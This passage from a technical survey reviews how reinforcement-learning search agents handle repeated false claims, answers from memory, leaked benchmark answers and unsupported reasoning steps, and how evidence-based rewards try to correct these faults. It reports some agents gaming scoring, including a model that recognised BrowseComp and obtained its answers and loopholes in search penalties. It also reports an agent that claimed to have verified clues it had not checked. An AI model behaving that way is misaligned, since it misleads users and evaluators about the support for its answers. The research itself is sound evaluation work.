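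One question asks when the man who employed the architect William Flannery entered the publishing business. The employer was William Randolph Hearst, and Wikipedia's article on Hearst gives 1887, but the copies gave 1890. When Search-R1 searched for Flannery, its top three results were all copies, and it answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

This was typical. Across five untrained models and seven released search agents, eight copies led the agent to switch to the false answer on 58% to 73% of the questions it had answered correctly before the researchers added anything. For Search-R1, those questions were about a quarter of the set. In the initial tests, which covered Search-R1 and three untrained models, a single copy overturned 29% to 48% of the correct answers. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one, switching on 63% of questions compared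 with 61%.

The copies also shortened the search, from an average of 2.49 searches per question for Search-R1 on the ordinary collection to about 1.9 with eight copies. The average was almost exactly as low when the eight copies instead stated the true answer in the same words, so the agent was reacting to a stated answer whether or not it was true.

The researchers tested three 7-billion-parameter agents, one untrained and two they had trained, on questions the agents had previously answered correctly. The agents retrieved the original passage in 53% to 72% of attempts when one copy was present, but in only 20% to 31% when there were eight. With eight copies, they followed the copies 25% to 34% of the time when they retrieved the original and 70% to 85% of the time when they didn't. Part of this difference may arise because agents find the original more often on easier questions.

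### Why agents stop at the first stated answer

Yang and colleagues blame the combination of answer-only rewards and clean training data. In an ordinary copy of Wikipedia, a passage that states an answer is usually right. An agent that copies "Grey Petrel" from the first page it finds earns the same reward of 1 as an agent that goes on to check the shipping register.

Checking can even lower the expected reward. Let *p* be the chance that the first stated answer is right, *p*′ the chance that the answer is right after checking, and ε the chance that the longer attempt hits a limit and ends without an answer. Checking pays only if

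(1 − ε)*p*′ > *p*

Suppose ε is 0.03. If checking raises the chance of being right from 0.90 to 0.92, the expected reward falls from 0.90 to about 0.89. If false claims are common and checking raises the chance of being right from 0.40 to 0.60, the expected reward rises from 0.40 to about 0.58. The same answer-only reward can therefore discourage checking in one collection of documents and encourage it in another.

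Early stopping has also been observed outside this experiment. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a result from another benchmark, SeekBench, where agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of attempts.

Search-R1 made only about two searches when eight copies of the false claim were present, even after its limit was raised from four searches to eight. Forcing it to make at least three raised the share of all attempts that reached the source to 29.5%, but it still followed the false claim on 55.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Extra searches don't help much if the agent uses them to confirm an answer it already has. For example, when asked who wrote a song by the performer of "The Story", Search-R1 read copies naming Tim Hanseroth instead of Phil Hanseroth, the right answer, and searched next for "Tim Hanseroth".

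### What training adds

Most of this credulity existed before any search training. In the initial tests, Search-R1 followed the false claims only four to five points more often than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. In the main results, the gap was about ten points with eight copies. The table compares untrained models with versions that Yang and colleagues trained themselves. The source columns cover all 1,114 questions, including those the agent never answered correctly, so their figures are lower than the 20% to 31% above.

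| Model, eight false copies | Followed claim, untrained | Followed claim, exact match | Followed claim, EchoSpec | Reached source, untrained | Reached source, exact match | Reached source, EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 62.5% | 71.5% | 30.4% | 5.1% | 11.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% | 7.1% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama 8B | 70.0% | 66.7% | 30.6% | 10.8% | 17.6% | 26.5% |

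Exact-match training made both Qwen models about nine points more likely to follow the claim and Llama about three points less likely. It also made all three reach the source more often. In a test with a different search engine, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's searches on the ordinary collection from 1.2 to 2.5 per question. The agents learned to search more, but not enough to get past eight copies.

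The loss of abstention during training could explain why Qwen and Llama differ. An untrained Qwen model often abstains, which doesn't count as following the claim, whereas an untrained Llama model rarely does, so training had little abstention to remove. However, Search-R1 followed the claims just as often when the prompt allowed abstention, so this can't be the whole explanation.

In EchoSpec's training, the agent practiced on collections with added copies of true and false claims in the same wording, so it couldn't recognize a false claim by its style. Before reinforcement learning, the agent imitated searches by a 32-billion-parameter model that had been told which articles led to the source. The researchers kept only searches that reached the right result and in which the model had come across each article's title before searching for it, then removed the hints. The agent then went through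 reinforcement learning with the λ-reward, which penalizes wrong answers.

Neither training stage was enough alone. The 7-billion-parameter agent followed eight copies on 47.2% of questions when trained only by imitation, and on 69.4% when trained only by reinforcement learning, which was no better than exact-match training. Presumably the untrained model searched past the copies so rarely that the reward had almost nothing to reinforce. Removing the full method's penalty for wrong answers, or either of its two rewards for finding evidence, barely changed the result. Those terms seem to have mattered less here than showing the agent how to keep searching.

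With eight copies present, the finished agent averaged 2.8 searches and was 16.7% accurate, compared with 6.8% for Search-R1, but this was still well below its own 27.3% on the ordinary collection. Its resistance to false claims also depended partly on familiar wording. It followed 19.0% of the false claims written by the model that had supplied its training claims, but 38.8% of those written by another model.

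### Searching when there is no need

Answer-only training can also produce the opposite fault, making agents search when they don't need to. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with answer F1 as the reward. By step 50, the agent in their preliminary study had almost stopped answering without searching. In their final tests, agents of three sizes searched on every question they could have answered from memory. The 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 2.94 searches per question, and 15.4% of its searches came after it had enough evidence.

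Wang and colleagues listed "no search" as a fault of agents trained with a very similar reward. In the CaRR study of evidence-based rewards, tool use fell during GRPO training. An answer-only reward evidently doesn't determine how much an agent searches, because the same answer earns the same reward however many searches the agent makes.

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each search. When Tang and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell below that of the agent with no penalty, and training then collapsed at around step 250. Under this penalty, a wrong answer after no searches scores higher than a wrong answer after three. If every attempt in a group fails, the scores differ only by the number of searches, and GRPO magnifies that difference, just as it magnifies a small penalty for wrong answers. The agent then learns to stop searching on the questions it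 can't yet answer.

SAAS applies the penalty only when the answer is fully correct:

reward = F1 − penalty, if F1 = 1
reward = F1, otherwise

To set the penalty, the software runs the agent eight times on each question, four of them with search switched off. If at least two of those four attempts are right, the software treats the question as not needing search, and a correct attempt loses 0.05 for each search it makes. If none of the four is right but at least one attempt with search is, the agent loses 0.05 only for each search beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used. Other questions carry no penalty. The software repeats this sorting during training because the agent's abilities change. The share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

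A failed attempt can't raise its score by searching less, as it could under a fixed search penalty. A small loophole remains, because an agent that has made five unnecessary searches scores 0.75 for the exact answer, "Grey Petrel", but 0.8 for "Grey Petrel ship", which is scored by F1 and avoids the penalty.

Tang and colleagues also wait until accuracy stops improving before they apply the penalty. Applying it from the start cut the 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. The table compares full SAAS with training on F1 alone.

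| Model | Searches, F1 only | Searches, SAAS | Accuracy, F1 only | Accuracy, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.26 | 1.13 | 46.5% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.94 | 0.97 | 50.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 1.25 | 53.6% | 52.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter agent made two thirds fewer searches and lost only 1.5 points of accuracy overall, but most of that loss came from multi-hop questions. Its score fell 4.0 points on HotpotQA and 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while its scores on the simpler question sets hardly changed.

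The definition of an unnecessary search is also debatable. SAAS takes the shortest successful attempt as its standard, even if that attempt copied the first answer it saw and happened to be right. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) similarly counts every search after the first hit as redundant. In the Flannery example, the agent has already seen a stated answer before it runs the search that finds Hearst's article. A penalty learned on a clean copy of Wikipedia could discourage that search, and Tang and colleagues didn't test their agents against false claims.

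### Small models and frontier agents

These experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, mostly limited to four or five searches of a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The arithmetic of a shared score is the same for a model of any size, but the measured rates may not hold at other sizes. Zhao and colleagues note that agents can almost always answer ordinary multi-hop questions within eight searches, so these datasets give agents little reason to learn to search for longer.

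On BrowseComp, by contrast, an agent that habitually stopped after two queries could hardly score 90%. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed BrowseComp attempts to exploration failures, in which the agent never established a reliable direction for its search. Training on such questions should also discourage early stopping, since the first plausible answer is usually wrong.

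Frontier models can still stop too soon on other tasks. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on sites designed to steer them towards worse products. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times on the hardest set. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best available. This resembles Search-R1's behavior, but *CAVEAT* doesn't show that an answer-only reward caused it.

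Repeated claims could be more or less of a problem on the live web than in Yang and colleagues' experiment. News sites and aggregators constantly copy one another, and some pages exist to manipulate search rankings. But a commercial search engine may rank an original source above its copies, which the experiment's retrievers lacked the information to do. The 58% to 73% result therefore measures how small agents behave when copies fill the top results, and we can infer little from it about how often a frontier agent would be misled in ordinary use.

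## Correct answers that the search does not support

An agent that answers "Grey Petrel" gets full marks whether or not anything it read supports the answer. It may have remembered the name from training, found a page that gives away the benchmark's answer, or guessed one of the links correctly. Researchers have measured recall from training and lucky guesses fairly well, but they have much less data on leaked answers.

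### Answers from memory

The simplest way to test whether a model can answer from memory is to take away its search tools. *LiveBrowseComp* did this with six models on four benchmarks, counting a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct. Without searching, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4%. Kimi K2.6 solved 62.0% of BrowseComp-ZH.

These figures are higher than a single attempt would give, and the instructions encouraged guessing by telling the models to commit to their best answer when uncertain. They also show only that a model could answer from memory, not that it does so when it can search. Still, they make BrowseComp scores harder to interpret. With search tools and four attempts, MiniMax reached 73.0% and DeepSeek 69.8%. These scores make the two look almost equally good at searching, but MiniMax could have produced more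 than twice as many of the answers as DeepSeek without searching.

The team then kept the search tool but removed the pages that supported the answer, using BrowseComp-Plus, where the documents are labelled and this is possible. Every model did worse than it had without the search tool.

| Model | No search | Search, supporting pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
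| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

The team's explanation is that agents mainly use search to confirm guesses, and that when they find no confirmation, misleading pages lead them to abandon correct guesses. The default search instructions, which told agents to cross-check their sources and avoid unsupported speculation, may also explain part of the drop. An agent that followed them and found nothing would have good reason not to offer a name from memory, but it would score zero. The published results don't separate agents that gave a wrong name from agents that gave none.

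The low scores in the last column suggest that agents don't often submit remembered answers that no page supports. If they did, they should have kept scoring well after the pages disappeared. It seems that an agent more often remembers a candidate and then looks for confirmation, which is a legitimate way to do research. An agent that suspects the *Grey Petrel* from the start and then finds it in the shipping register has a supported answer, but its score doesn't show that it could have found the ship without the hunch.

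The team also traced where each query came from. In more than half of them, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. In later rounds the share passed 60%. This is only weak evidence that the agents rely on memory, because a question written backwards from its answer contains no names, so any solver has to propose some candidates before searching for them. A second finding is harder to explain this way. When a search did return a supporting document, the four agents examined used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

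### Questions too new to remember

To test searching without help from memory, the team wrote 335 new questions. Each includes at least one clue from the 90 days before the benchmark was built, so older information alone should not be enough to answer it. The clues come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. The team kept only obscure events because a model could quickly learn about famous ones. For news, this cut 459,000 articles to about 1,000.

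The question writers first had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions. Three other people then tried each new question, and the team discarded it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. To look for alternative answers, the team had four models make eight attempts each, and reviewers checked every candidate answer. A separate group solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the two sets seem about equally hard for humans.

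Without search, every model scored below 2%. The table lists scores with search for six of the eleven models tested, this time averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
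| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

Scores fell by about 29 points on average across the eleven models. Losing the help of memory probably accounts for much of the drop, but GLM 5.1 could answer only about half as many questions from memory as MiniMax, and its score fell slightly further. All the agents used the same search service, which may cover new and obscure pages poorly. The people in the comparison, who also searched the web, did not find the new questions harder.

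The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new benchmark was 0.74, which is still substantial. The correlation between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH was higher, at 0.87, but with eleven models the difference could easily be chance. The team's conclusion that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance on new questions is therefore too strong.

New questions also lose their advantage over time. Models trained after spring 2026 may have learned the facts behind the current ones, so the test has to be rebuilt regularly, and each version takes a lot of expert labor.

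### Right and wrong marks in training

Memory also affects training. As noted in the last section, 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions had supporting documents that were missing from the copy of Wikipedia that Zhao and colleagues used. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these, just over half, correctly at least once. It answered 831 of them correctly on every attempt, so they had no effect on training. The other 866 had mixed results and did affect it.

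Some of these correct answers may not have come from memory. An agent can guess which of two films came out first, and another article may contain the fact missing with the labelled document. But the missing documents clearly distorted training. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the 3,321 questions and trained again, the gap of two to six points between agents trained on the original collection and those trained on the completed one almost disappeared. Search-R1 averaged 45.8% with the original and 46.1% with the completed collection.

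Exact match can also punish good research, because some reference answers are bad. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SearchGym*, had a language model with 72 billion parameters check Search-R1's training questions. It flagged 20.64% of them:

- 12.75% have answers that change over time
- 4.71% are unclear
- 2.82% have a factually wrong reference
- 0.36% mix languages

One question asks for the name of the monkey in *The Lion King*, and the stored answer is "Kwaheri". An agent that finds the right name, Rafiki, scores zero. Another asks for the rank of India's economy without giving a year, and the stored answer is "seventh".

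The 20.64% figure probably overestimates how often training penalizes a correct answer. A language model did the checking, and the largest category includes answers that were right when the dataset was made. Search-R1 searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so it may well find those older answers. The unclear and factually wrong questions, 7.5% in total, are a bigger concern.

SearchGym avoids both kinds of error by using a fictional world. Software generates fictional people, cities and companies, a language model writes about 3,600 documents on them, and the questions follow links between the documents. The software keeps a link only if at least five of 15 test queries find the document it leads to. No model can have memorized these facts beforehand, and every reference answer agrees with the documents. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 17.6% of the simple questions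 and 3.3% of the complex ones. After training, it answered 75.0% and 40.6%.

The training carried over to real questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 58.6% on seven Wikipedia question sets, compared with 56.6% for the best version of ASearcher, a rival agent of the same size. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cleaner rewards, because the SearchGym agent also practiced on progressively harder questions, chose which pages to open, and finished training with 200 steps on ordinary Wikipedia questions.

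### Leaked answers

Benchmark answers reach public pages mostly because researchers share their work, and a useful example in a paper includes the answer. The LiveBrowseComp paper prints several of its questions with their answers, and the whole dataset can be downloaded. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) prints three research questions with their answers and describes agents' attempts at them step by step. The researchers also released 1,000 recorded attempts. Other researchers need this material to check the work, but a search engine can index it like any other page.

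An agent may find a page containing the leaked answer during the test, perhaps by searching for an unusual phrase from the question. The page may instead have been in the model's training data, in which case the answer looks just like ordinary knowledge. Both cases differ from the Claude Opus 4.6 runs mentioned earlier, in which Anthropic found that the model had recognised BrowseComp and obtained its answers.

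The closed-book test can't show whether a model saw the questions in training or answered them from general knowledge. LiveBrowseComp argues that a model with broad knowledge can answer many BrowseComp questions without having seen them, which is surely true of some questions. But broad knowledge doesn't readily explain why MiniMax M2.5 did best. At 230 billion parameters, it is the smallest of the models whose size is known, yet it answered nearly twice as many questions from memory as any other model in the table above. Exposure to the questions in training would explain this, but so might differences in how each model was run, and the paper tests neither explanation.

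Each available defense against leaked answers covers part of the problem. A fixed document collection keeps leaked pages out of the search results but does nothing about leaks in the training data. New questions avoid both kinds of leak until someone publishes them. Reading the trajectory shows whether an agent opened a page containing the benchmark's answer, but not whether it had learned the answer earlier. None of these studies estimated how many correct BrowseComp answers come from leaks.

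### Unsupported steps in successful searches

An agent can also search honestly, get one of the links wrong or leave it unchecked, and still reach the right answer. Suppose it never establishes where the botanist taught. It assumes the school was Quill's, because Quill is the only shipowner it has found, and looks up his largest ship. It answers "Grey Petrel", which is correct, and the score does not show that the agent relied on an assumption.

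Wang and colleagues measured how common this is. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two agent frameworks, on 465 questions from GAIA, xbench-DeepSearch and BrowseComp, which gave 2,790 trajectories. They divided each trajectory into segments with a single local aim, such as checking a source. A segment counted as an error if it introduced or relied on a mistaken, unsupported or premature judgment that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent later corrected did not count. Language models flagged possible errors, and human experts checked them.

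Annotators found at least one error in 97.3% of the failed trajectories and 36.9% of the successful ones. Since 67.7% of all trajectories contained an error, about half of all trajectories must have ended in a correct answer, roughly 500 of them despite an error. The true number may be higher, because the annotators could see the correct answer while they worked and may have looked less hard for mistakes in searches that succeeded.

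In one successful case, the question described a historian who had given seven talks on the siege of Leningrad over two years. The main agent delegated the search to a second agent, which reported a historian with seven matching talks. The record contains no searches by the second agent, and several of the talks it listed weren't clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the report, added that it had confirmed every other clue, and gave the right answer.

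Agents made few errors while searching and many when drawing conclusions. Errors made up 2.9% of retrieval segments, compared with 60.5% of segments in which the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote its final answer. Gaps in the evidence were the most common type of error, but trajectories with such gaps failed less often than trajectories with several rarer types. Scoring based on the answer is therefore relatively likely to miss the most common type of error.

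*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) analyzes Search-R1 in a similar way, using 500 questions from each of three datasets. People checked each trajectory with the help of labels suggested by a language model. The table covers only trajectories that ended in a correct answer.

| Dataset | Correct answers out of 500 | No step error | Claim with no evidence | Claim drawn from an irrelevant document |
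|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | about 281 | 80.4% | 11.3% | 4.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | about 194 | 44.9% | 21.6% | 29.9% |
| MuSiQue | about 56 | 56.3% | 31.0% | 9.1% |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, more than half of the correct answers came from a flawed search. The share on MuSiQue was 56.3%, but that figure is much less certain because Search-R1 answered only 11.2% of the questions correctly, or about 56. The 95% range is roughly 43% to 69%, so the data can't show whether the share is higher or lower than on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

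Across the three datasets, about 35% of correct answers had a flawed step, close to the 36.9% for the larger models. The two studies used different questions and defined errors differently, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Still, the results suggest that the problem isn't confined to small agents.

### Finding unsupported steps automatically

People can't read every trajectory in a benchmark, let alone in training, so Jeon and colleagues built software called GraphRail to check them. A language model breaks the question, the retrieved documents and the agent's reasoning into simple facts, such as "Anders Quill founded the school in Tarnvik". The software then compares the three lists by similarity of meaning. If the reasoning names a founder and no document does, the claim is unsupported. If a document names a different founder, there is a conflict. GraphRail flags a trajectory for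 either fault, or if the agent never retrieved the evidence for one of the question's clues.

Precision here is the share of flagged trajectories that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty trajectories that the software flags. The table uses Search-R1's trajectories on HotpotQA to compare GraphRail with three language models that judge the reasoning directly. The last column is calculated from the published figures, counting every trajectory as faulty unless the annotators labeled it error-free. The last row is a hypothetical detector that flags everything.

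| Detector | Precision | Recall | Sound trajectories wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRail (4 billion parameters) | 58.1% | 96.0% | about 84% |
| Self-RAG (7 billion) | 66.5% | 60.9% | about 37% |
| IBM Granite (8 billion) | 73.9% | 63.1% | about 27% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.8% | 56.2% | about 14% |
| Flag everything | 54.8% | 100% | 100% |

GraphRail misses very few faulty trajectories, but it also flags most of the sound ones. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it wrongly flags about 62% of sound trajectories, compared with about 9% for GPT-4.1-mini. It flags a trajectory if it fails to match even one claim to a document, which probably explains many of the false alarms.

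Jeon and colleagues rank the detectors by F6, a version of F1 that gives recall far more weight than precision. On HotpotQA, GraphRail scores 94.3 and GPT-4.1-mini scores 56.7, but flagging every trajectory as faulty would score about 98. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well each detector separates sound searches from faulty ones. GPT-4.1-mini separates them better on this dataset, although it misses more than two fifths of the faulty trajectories.

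A detector with many false alarms can still be useful while the agent is working, since a false alarm may lead only to an extra search. Search-R1's accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 38.8% to as much as 46.4% when it received GraphRail's warnings during its searches. The same warnings slightly lowered the accuracy of ReAct, a different agent design, on two of the three datasets.

Finding the exact step that went wrong is harder. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, TELBench, from 1,000 of their faulty trajectories and asked newer models to mark the errors. GPT-5.4 had 43.4% precision and 34.0% recall on the 600 easier trajectories, and 53.0% precision but only 23.5% recall on the 400 harder ones. Their method, DRIFT, has the model list the agent's main claims, check the evidence for each, and trace which later steps depended on the unsupported ones. With DRIFT, GPT-5.4's precision and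 recall rose to 64.2% and 63.3% on the easier set and to 69.1% and 35.6% on the harder one. Even the best combination of model and method identified the first error in only 24.1% of trajectories. Every trajectory in TELBench contains an error, so these results don't show how often the models would mark errors in a sound search.

Judges do no better when told that the answer is wrong. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed trajectories, averaging about 65,000 tokens each, and asked models to find the decisive error, name its cause and propose a repair. The best existing method, using GPT-5.5, did all three correctly in 26.6% of cases. Their own method, which combines three separate readings of the trajectory, did so in 32.3%. When Kimi K2.6 resumed its failed LiveBrowseComp searches with the proposed repairs, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 45.1%. But identifying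 the failed searches required reference answers, which nobody has in ordinary use.

Judging how well an agent organized its search doesn't solve the problem either. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 1,350 trajectories from five agents into diagrams showing which search results led to which later queries and to the answer. They scored each diagram on whether the evidence was arranged to suit the question, whether the searches behind the answer covered the question's clues, and how much the answer relied on the model's unsupported knowledge.

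This score predicted whether the answer was correct in 77.6% of cases, compared with 73.8% for a GPT-5.2 judge that read the whole trajectory. The judge recognized only 47.5% of the correct trajectories, compared with 75.0% for the diagrams, but when it predicted a correct answer it was right about 84% of the time, compared with about 73% for the diagrams. GraphRail and its competing methods showed the same trade-off, but their task was to find unsupported steps rather than to predict the mark.

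Sang and colleagues then examined 100 cases in which the diagram score and the answer disagreed. In 68 of them, a well-organized search had led to a wrong answer. One agent decided without evidence that a question's clues pointed to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic. It retrieved facts that contradicted this but kept collecting information about its candidate. The search still scored well because its queries covered the clues in an orderly way. In the other 32 cases, the answer was correct but the search scored low. Some of these agents had taken shortcuts from memory, but more had searched too much, with many near-identical queries, so a low score doesn't prove that an answer lacks support.

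### When a correct answer is enough

How an agent found a correct answer hardly matters for a single question, such as what a ship was called, if someone can easily check the answer. An unsupported step may also be harmless, as when an agent skips a clue that would have confirmed its candidate anyway.

Most users, however, have no reference answer to compare with, so the search is their best evidence for whether to believe the agent's answer. The figures from Wang and colleagues imply that about 96% of the trajectories without an error ended in a correct answer, compared with about 27% of those with one. The annotators knew the correct answers, which probably exaggerates the gap, but this bias would have to be very large to account for all of it. A user who sees that the agent never established where the botanist taught has a good reason to check "Grey Petrel" before relying on it.

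A user may also rely on more than the name. The agent that identified the historian gave the right answer, but it also said it had verified all the clues, including the seven talks. It had not established the claim about the talks, so anyone who repeated that claim would have been passing on unsupported information.

The reply is weakest when people use past accuracy to predict how an agent will do on new questions. People tend to use search agents to find things they don't know, often about recent events. GLM 5.1 averaged 68.0% on BrowseComp but 33.9% on questions with recent clues, so a user who relied on the first figure would trust the model far too much on the second kind of question.

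During training, giving an agent full marks for a lucky guess encourages it to guess more. Some developers therefore withhold part of the reward unless the agent has also found evidence for its answer.

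## Rewarding evidence and reasoning as well as the answer

A process reward depends on the search steps, the evidence or the reasoning as well as the answer. Researchers disagree about whether it trains better agents. A method that rewards cited evidence beat answer-only training on BrowseComp, but three methods that credit each search step separately showed no consistent benefit in a controlled comparison on easier questions.

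### How CaRR checks the evidence

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, introduce citation-aware rubric rewards, or CaRR. A rubric is a marking checklist, and here each item is one fact that a complete solution would establish. Before training starts, a language model splits every question into such facts, with placeholders for the names that the agent has to find. The moss question might become:

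1. Botanist B named moss M after her sister.
2. B taught at school S.
3. Shipowner Q founded S.
4. Ship X was Q's largest ship.

CaRR marks only the agent's final response, which must include an explanation with citations. A model judge first looks for an explicit name for each placeholder and drops any fact whose placeholders are not all named. The software then gathers the text that the agent retrieved from the pages it cites (at most 20), and the judge decides whether that text fully supports each remaining fact. Starting from the answer, the software moves from one supported fact to another whenever they share a name. The evidence score is the share of facts on the checklist that it can reach this way.

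Suppose the response names everything and cites good pages for facts 1, 3 and 4, but no page that places Varnholt at the school. The software gets from the *Grey Petrel* to Quill and then to the school, where the chain stops. The fact about the moss is true and cited, but nothing connects it to the ship, so the response scores 2 out of 4. Without this last check, it would score 3, and an agent could also earn credit by citing any botanist who named a moss after a sister.

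CaRR doesn't compare the intermediate names with stored ones, so nobody has to label them. But an agent can build a well-cited chain to the wrong ship. If a second shipowner in another port fit all the clues, his ship would get a perfect evidence score.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues checked the judge by hand on ten trajectories. It judged 97.7% of 128 names and 95.1% of 164 facts correctly. But these trajectories came from a model that had not yet trained against the judge, so the figures don't show how often an agent could learn to fool it.

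### Combining evidence with the answer

The training method, C-GRPO, adds the evidence score to ordinary GRPO. Let *O* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *E* the attempt's evidence score, and *E*max the highest evidence score in the group. The reward is

*R* = (1 − α)*O* + α*O*(*E* / *E*max)

where α sets how much of the reward depends on evidence. An attempt that breaks the required format or exceeds its length limit gets zero.

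In an example with α = 0.3, the best evidence score in a group of three attempts at a question with ten facts is 0.8.

| Attempt | Facts linked | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if only the answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 4 of 10 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 | +0.53 | +0.71 |
| Right answer | 8 of 10 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.00 | +0.87 | +0.71 |
| Wrong answer | 6 of 10 | 0 | −1.40 | −1.41 |

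The wrong attempt gets no reward for its six facts. Verma's gate similarly made the extra rewards depend on F1, but here every wrong answer gets no extra reward at all.

Rewarding evidence matters most when every attempt in a group is right, because answer-only GRPO then gives the model nothing to learn from. Suppose four of eight right attempts link four facts each and the other four link eight. C-GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, so training makes the poorly supported right answers less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of α here, as it cancelled the penalty for wrong answers in a group with none right.

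When every attempt is wrong, all the rewards are zero and C-GRPO learns nothing either. *ARBOR* (2026) points out that in search training, all the attempts in a group often have the same outcome, leaving only differences in process to learn from. C-GRPO uses those differences on questions the agent always solves but not on questions it never solves.

### Results on long searches

Zhang, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate 832 successful searches by a stronger model, then went through reinforcement learning on 2,234 synthetic multi-hop questions using the live web. Each attempt in the second stage could contain at most 64,000 tokens (word fragments). The researchers tested the agents at that limit and at twice that limit. The table shows the percentage of BrowseComp questions answered correctly.

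| Training | 4B, 64k | 4B, 128k | 30B, 64k | 30B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.7 | 14.1 | 12.2 | 20.5 |
| Then GRPO | 12.9 | 14.7 | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| Then C-GRPO | 13.9 | 17.5 | 17.9 | 24.8 |

At 64k, the larger C-GRPO agent leads by 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. At 128k, it leads by 5.9 points, more than three standard errors. Averaged over BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, xbench-DeepSearch and the text-only part of GAIA, its lead grows from 2.6 points at 64k to 6.0 at 128k. The standard errors account only for the choice of questions, not for how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training.

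With 128k tokens, the larger GRPO agent scored 1.6 points lower on BrowseComp than the model it started from, a difference that could be due to chance. But both sizes also did worse than their starting models on xbench-DeepSearch, and the smaller agent fell from 46.0% to 41.1% on GAIA. Both improved on BrowseComp-ZH. Answer-only training seems to have taught the agents to finish within 64k tokens but made them somewhat less able to use more.

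The number of tool calls supports this reading. It fell early in training under both rewards, as the agents learned not to hit the limit. It then rose slightly with GRPO before continuing to fall, but kept rising with C-GRPO without lowering the agent's training accuracy.

The researchers also took BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the larger model had solved, and counted the facts that the versions' responses established. The questions had 10.1 facts on average.

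| Training | Pages cited | Facts with all names given | Facts supported | Facts linked to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Then GRPO | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Then C-GRPO | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Among correct answers, C-GRPO links 30% more facts than GRPO, but still only about half of them. The comparison also favors C-GRPO, because linked facts are what it was trained on. An agent gets no credit for a clue it checked but left out of its explanation, so some of the gain may come from fuller explanations, though the rise in tool calls suggests that not all of it does.

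One of their training questions asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. Its clues start with a charity that funds three health organizations and go on to a hospital, a city of stone buildings and a bus depot. The GRPO and C-GRPO agents both answered correctly, so an exact-match reward would give each of them 1. The GRPO agent recognized the road from the last few clues and answered after 21 rounds. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul for the city but settled on neither. The C-GRPO agent took 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited pages for the charity, the hospital and the depot.

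The C-GRPO agent could still accept evidence that didn't match a clue. In a BrowseComp search that Zhang, Lv and colleagues present as fully solved, one clue described a spy who had blown their cover to a group of foreign officers. The agent found a page that described an old acquaintance recognizing the spy. It noted the mismatch in its reasoning, decided it could cite the page anyway, and concluded that it had covered everything.

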